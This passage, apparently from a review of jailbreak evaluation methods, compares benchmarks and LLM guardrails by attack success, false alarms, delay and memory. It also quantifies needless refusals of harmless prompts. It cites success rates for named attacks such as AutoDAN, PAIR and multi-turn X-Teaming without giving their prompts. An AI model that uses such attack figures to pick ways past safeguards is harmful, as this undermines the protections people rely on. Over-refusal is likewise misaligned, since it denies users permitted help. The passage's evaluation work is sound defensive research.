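Yi and colleagues explain the main kinds of judge and warn that different definitions of success make results inconsistent, but they don't apply the warning to the figures they quote. For example, they give 35% as the highest success rate of the attack AutoDAN on Llama 2, and 95% for the retrained version of GPT-4, without naming the judge or the number of attempts in either case. Their formula also counts prompts, so it cannot represent the per-example rule. The survey of guardrails by Wang and colleagues defines success better, because it includes the judge and the harmful objective in the attacker's goal.

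The benchmarks follow more of the rules than the surveys do. *HarmBench* (2024), by Mazeika and colleagues, aims for broad coverage, comparable results and reliable metrics. Its first release covered 18 attack methods and 33 models. It fixes the list of harmful behaviours and the length of responses, and supplies a classifier as the judge. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) says that HarmBench also specifies its threat model clearly.

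HarmBench has weaknesses that following the older guidelines would have revealed. Mazeika and colleagues highlight the robustness of their own defence, R2D2, against GCG, the attack they trained it on. Beyer and colleagues report that R2D2 remains vulnerable to PAIR, which works differently. They also found that HarmBench's attack code often fails to exclude inputs that no real user could type. Mazeika and colleagues fixed the length of responses because they observed that success rates fall as responses get longer. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge causes this drop, since adding text to the end of a harmful answer should rarely make it harmless.

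JailbreakBench also holds the requests and the judge fixed, and it states whether each attack is white-box, black-box or transfer. StrongREJECT comes closest to the per-example rule by reporting a figure for the best jailbreak on each request. Chouldechova and colleagues approve of this kind of standardisation but consider it insufficient. If a shared judge makes more mistakes on one model than on another, every team that uses it will get the same wrong ranking.

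## Measuring what a defence costs ordinary users

A chatbot that refused every request would stop every jailbreak, but nobody could use it. The older texts therefore cover a defence's effect on ordinary inputs as well as on attacks. Attacks may be a tiny share of the prompts a chatbot receives, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce many more false alarms than there are attacks.

### Accuracy without attacks

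Carlini and colleagues include accuracy on ordinary inputs in the most serious group of items on their checklist, where a mistake can invalidate every claim made for a defence. How much accuracy a designer can acceptably lose depends on how often attackers appear and how much damage they do. They argue that any loss may be too much if attacks are very rare and don't do much damage.

Some defences reject suspicious inputs instead of classifying them. A guardrail might give each prompt a danger score and block those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless prompts. Carlini and colleagues suggest showing this trade-off with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of attacks caught against the share of harmless inputs blocked at every threshold. A filter that blocked prompts at random would produce a diagonal line,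 and a better filter's curve rises above it.

The designer also has to decide which unusual inputs the system must accept. Carlini and colleagues give the example of noisy inputs, which some systems can reject but others must classify correctly. The equivalent for a chatbot might be a prompt full of spelling mistakes, which a perplexity filter could wrongly flag as an attack.

### Tighter boundaries around known classes

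Biggio and Roli explain why a defence can make a classifier work less well for ordinary users. Training examples cover only some of the possible inputs. Elsewhere, a classifier can assign any class without making more errors in training, and attackers exploit these "blind spots". Designers can respond by retraining on simulated attacks or by rejecting unfamiliar inputs. Both methods tend to draw the boundary of each class more tightly around the training data, which leaves attackers less room but excludes more legitimate inputs. For example, a stricter threshold made the iCub robot reject ordinary pictures more often.

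These defences cannot stop an attack whose features match those of a legitimate input, as happened with the robot at larger budgets. Chatbots face a version of this problem because a toxicologist and a poisoner may type the same question, and a filter that checks only the prompt has to treat them alike.

### The "no free lunch" theorem

The theorem that Papernot and colleagues included only in the 2016 version of their SoK rests on four main assumptions:

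- Ordinary inputs follow one probability distribution, $D$, and the attacker's inputs follow another, $\dot{D}$.
- The designer picks a model $h$ from a fixed family, such as all classifiers that separate two classes with a straight line, and has enough data to find the best one.
- An attacker is present with probability $q$, which is not extremely close to 0 or 1.
- The attack is effective against the whole family. Even the family's best model for the attacker's inputs does worse on them, by at least $\alpha_0$, than its best model for ordinary inputs does on those.

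Let $r_D(h)$ be the expected loss of model $h$ on ordinary inputs, $h^*$ the best model for those inputs, and $\dot{h}^*$ the best model for the attacker's inputs. The last assumption is then

$$r_{\dot{D}}(\dot{h}^*) \ge r_D(h^*) + \alpha_0$$

and the theorem states that, for every model $h$ in the family,

$$(1-q)\, r_D(h) + q\, r_{\dot{D}}(h) \ge r_D(h^*) + q\alpha_0$$

On ordinary inputs, no model in the family beats $h^*$, so $r_D(h) \ge r_D(h^*)$. On the attacker's inputs, no model beats $\dot{h}^*$, so $r_{\dot{D}}(h) \ge r_D(h^*) + \alpha_0$. Multiplying the first inequality by $1-q$ and the second by $q$, then adding them, proves the result. Choosing at random among several models does not help, because each one satisfies both inequalities, and so does their average.

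For example, suppose the lowest error rate any model in the family can reach is 2% on ordinary inputs and 22% on the attacker's inputs, and an attacker is present a tenth of the time. The overall error rate is then at least $0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 22\% = 4\%$.

Papernot and colleagues also considered a weaker definition, under which an effective attack only has to hurt the model in use. They rejected it because a designer could reduce the damage by collecting more data or retraining on the attacks. To illustrate the stronger definition, they describe a region with few training examples where the true boundary between the classes is curved. Even the straight line that best fits that region makes many mistakes.

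The theorem does not prove that a more robust model must be less accurate on ordinary inputs, because the inequality would still hold if one model were the best on both ordinary and adversarial inputs. Papernot and colleagues call the choice between robustness and better prediction a false one, since nobody can fool a perfect classifier. The tension they describe comes from limited data. The richer family of models in their second theorem needs more examples to avoid overfitting (learning accidental patterns in the training data), and the attacker may find a new attack against it.

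The theorem establishes even less about language models. It assumes that an effective attack exists, and Papernot and colleagues leave open when that is true. Language models form a very rich family, and a refusal is a correct response to a jailbreak, so the theorem doesn't rule out a model that refuses every attack and answers every harmless request. The theorem also needs a numerical loss for every output, which requires agreement on how bad each harmful answer or needless refusal is. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, $q$ is so small that the guaranteed extra loss, $q\alpha_0$, is almost zero, and a guardrail's false alarms can add far more loss than that.

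### One attack in 10,000 prompts

Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks. Its guardrail catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless prompts. It stops 95 attacks and blocks 9,999 harmless prompts, so fewer than one in 100 of the prompts it blocks is an attack. In general, if $q$ is now the share of prompts that are attacks, $t$ the share of attacks caught and $u$ the false alarm rate,

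$$\text{share of blocked prompts that are attacks} = \frac{qt}{qt + (1-q)u}$$

The company can move the threshold. The table gives four invented points on a ROC curve and what each would mean for the same million prompts.

| Attacks caught | False alarm rate | Attacks stopped | Harmless prompts blocked | Share of blocked prompts that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1% | 60 | about 1,000 | 5.7% |
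| 85% | 0.3% | 85 | about 3,000 | 2.8% |
| 95% | 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 99% | 8% | 99 | about 80,000 | 0.1% |

Going from 95% to 99% stops four more attacks and blocks about 70,000 more harmless prompts.

At the 95% setting, the guardrail blocks about 105 harmless prompts for every attack it stops, so it is worth having only if the company considers an attack at least 105 times as bad as a needless refusal. That is easy to accept for instructions that could help someone kill people, but not for rude jokes. The model might also have refused many of the attacks without the guardrail. If it would have refused three in four, the guardrail prevents only about 24 successful attacks, and the ratio rises to about 420 harmless prompts blocked for each one.

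Small tests cannot measure false alarms well enough for this calculation. If a guardrail blocks none of 1,000 harmless test prompts, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or 3,000 in every million harmless prompts.

### Thirteen guardrails compared

Besides refusing harmless requests, a defence can make answers worse, slow them down and use more computing power. Wang and colleagues measured most of these costs. They tested nine guardrails, four of them in two versions, against nine attacks. Their framework has three parts:

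- Security covers the attack success rate of the model and guardrail together, and the share of attacks that get past the guardrail alone. GPT-4o judged the responses, and only the highest score, 5 out of 5, counted as a success.
- Efficiency covers the extra delay and the extra graphics memory.
- Utility is the false alarm rate on 805 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look toxic.

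The table shows some of the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The scores for delay, memory and false alarms run from 0 for the worst of the thirteen versions to 1 for the best. The overall score is the average of these three scores and two security scores.

| Guardrail | Average attack success | Delay | Memory | False alarms | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | | | | |
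| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Llama Guard, on responses | 22.5% | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| SelfDefend, judging the user's intent | 15.0% | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| WildGuard, on responses | 15.8% | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WildGuard, on prompts | 14.3% | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| SelfDefend, looking for harmful passages | 16.0% | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
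| GuardReasoner, on prompts | 13.5% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

GuardReasoner, which reasons step by step before deciding, gave the best protection but came last overall because it was slow and used a lot of memory. Most of the other guardrails added no more than about half a second. SmoothLLM did worse than no guardrail, with an average attack success rate of 30.3%. One attack spread over several messages accounts for the whole increase. Another such attack, X-Teaming, succeeded more than 90% of the time against eleven of the thirteen versions.

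The overall score is a poor guide for a buyer. Llama Guard came second when applied to responses, although it reduced the average attack success rate by only 1.2 percentage points. Under the same formula, a filter that let everything through would score just under 0.7 and beat seven of the thirteen versions, because it would cause no delay, use no memory and raise no false alarms. Wang and colleagues do say the right choice depends on the situation. A company could instead set a maximum false alarm rate and a maximum delay, then compare protection among the guardrails that meet both limits.

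The highest false alarm rate on OR-Bench was 22.1%, for the version of SelfDefend that looks for harmful passages. Since OR-Bench consists of prompts that look toxic, the rate in ordinary use would probably be lower. On AlpacaEval's ordinary instructions, the highest rate was 8.3%, for GradientCuff. That would mean about 83,000 blocked prompts in the example above. Both figures come from test sets, so a company would need to measure the rate on its own users' prompts.

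Checking the response as well as the prompt reduced false alarms. WildGuard wrongly blocked more than 10% of the OR-Bench prompts when it checked prompts alone, but fewer than 5% when it also had the responses. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the extra context, since an alarming question may have a harmless answer. However, the guardrail can't check a response until the model finishes writing it.

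However, part of the improvement may not be real. If the model itself refuses a harmless request, a guardrail that checks the response has nothing to block, so the test records no false alarm even though the user gets no answer. To measure the full effect on users, a tester would count refusals by the model and the guardrail together and compare that total with the model's refusals alone.

Wang and colleagues also did not measure answer quality. This omission matters little for a filter that only allows or blocks, but SmoothLLM changes characters in the prompt, which could worsen the answer to a harmless question.

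### Costs in the other surveys

Wu and colleagues report only attack success rates in their comparison of GPT and DeepSeek models. GPT-4 Turbo complied with 9.7% of plain harmful requests, and the DeepSeek models with 34% to 42%. GPT-4 Turbo may be better at recognising harm, or it may refuse more of everything. A test without harmless requests cannot distinguish these explanations. The requests came from HarmBench, which deliberately leaves out requests that could be innocent in some contexts, although models would be most likely to refuse those needlessly. JailbreakBench is better suited to this question because it matches each harmful request with a harmless one.

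*SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, by Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the broadest list of side effects to measure: needless refusals and changes in answer quality, success at ordinary tasks, delay and computation. They tested defences on two small open models and found that protection varied widely with the model and the attack, and that defences could substantially increase refusals and delay and make the models less useful. They also argue that a defence should get credit only for the security it adds to the model's own refusals.

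Mia and colleagues point out that an agent may face the drawbacks of a defence repeatedly, as it plans, uses tools and checks its work. If a guardrail adds half a second to each of 20 steps, the task takes 10 seconds longer. If it also has a 1% chance of wrongly blocking each step, independently of the others, the chance that it interrupts a harmless task is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. A false alarm rate that is tolerable for a chatbot could therefore make an agent unreliable.
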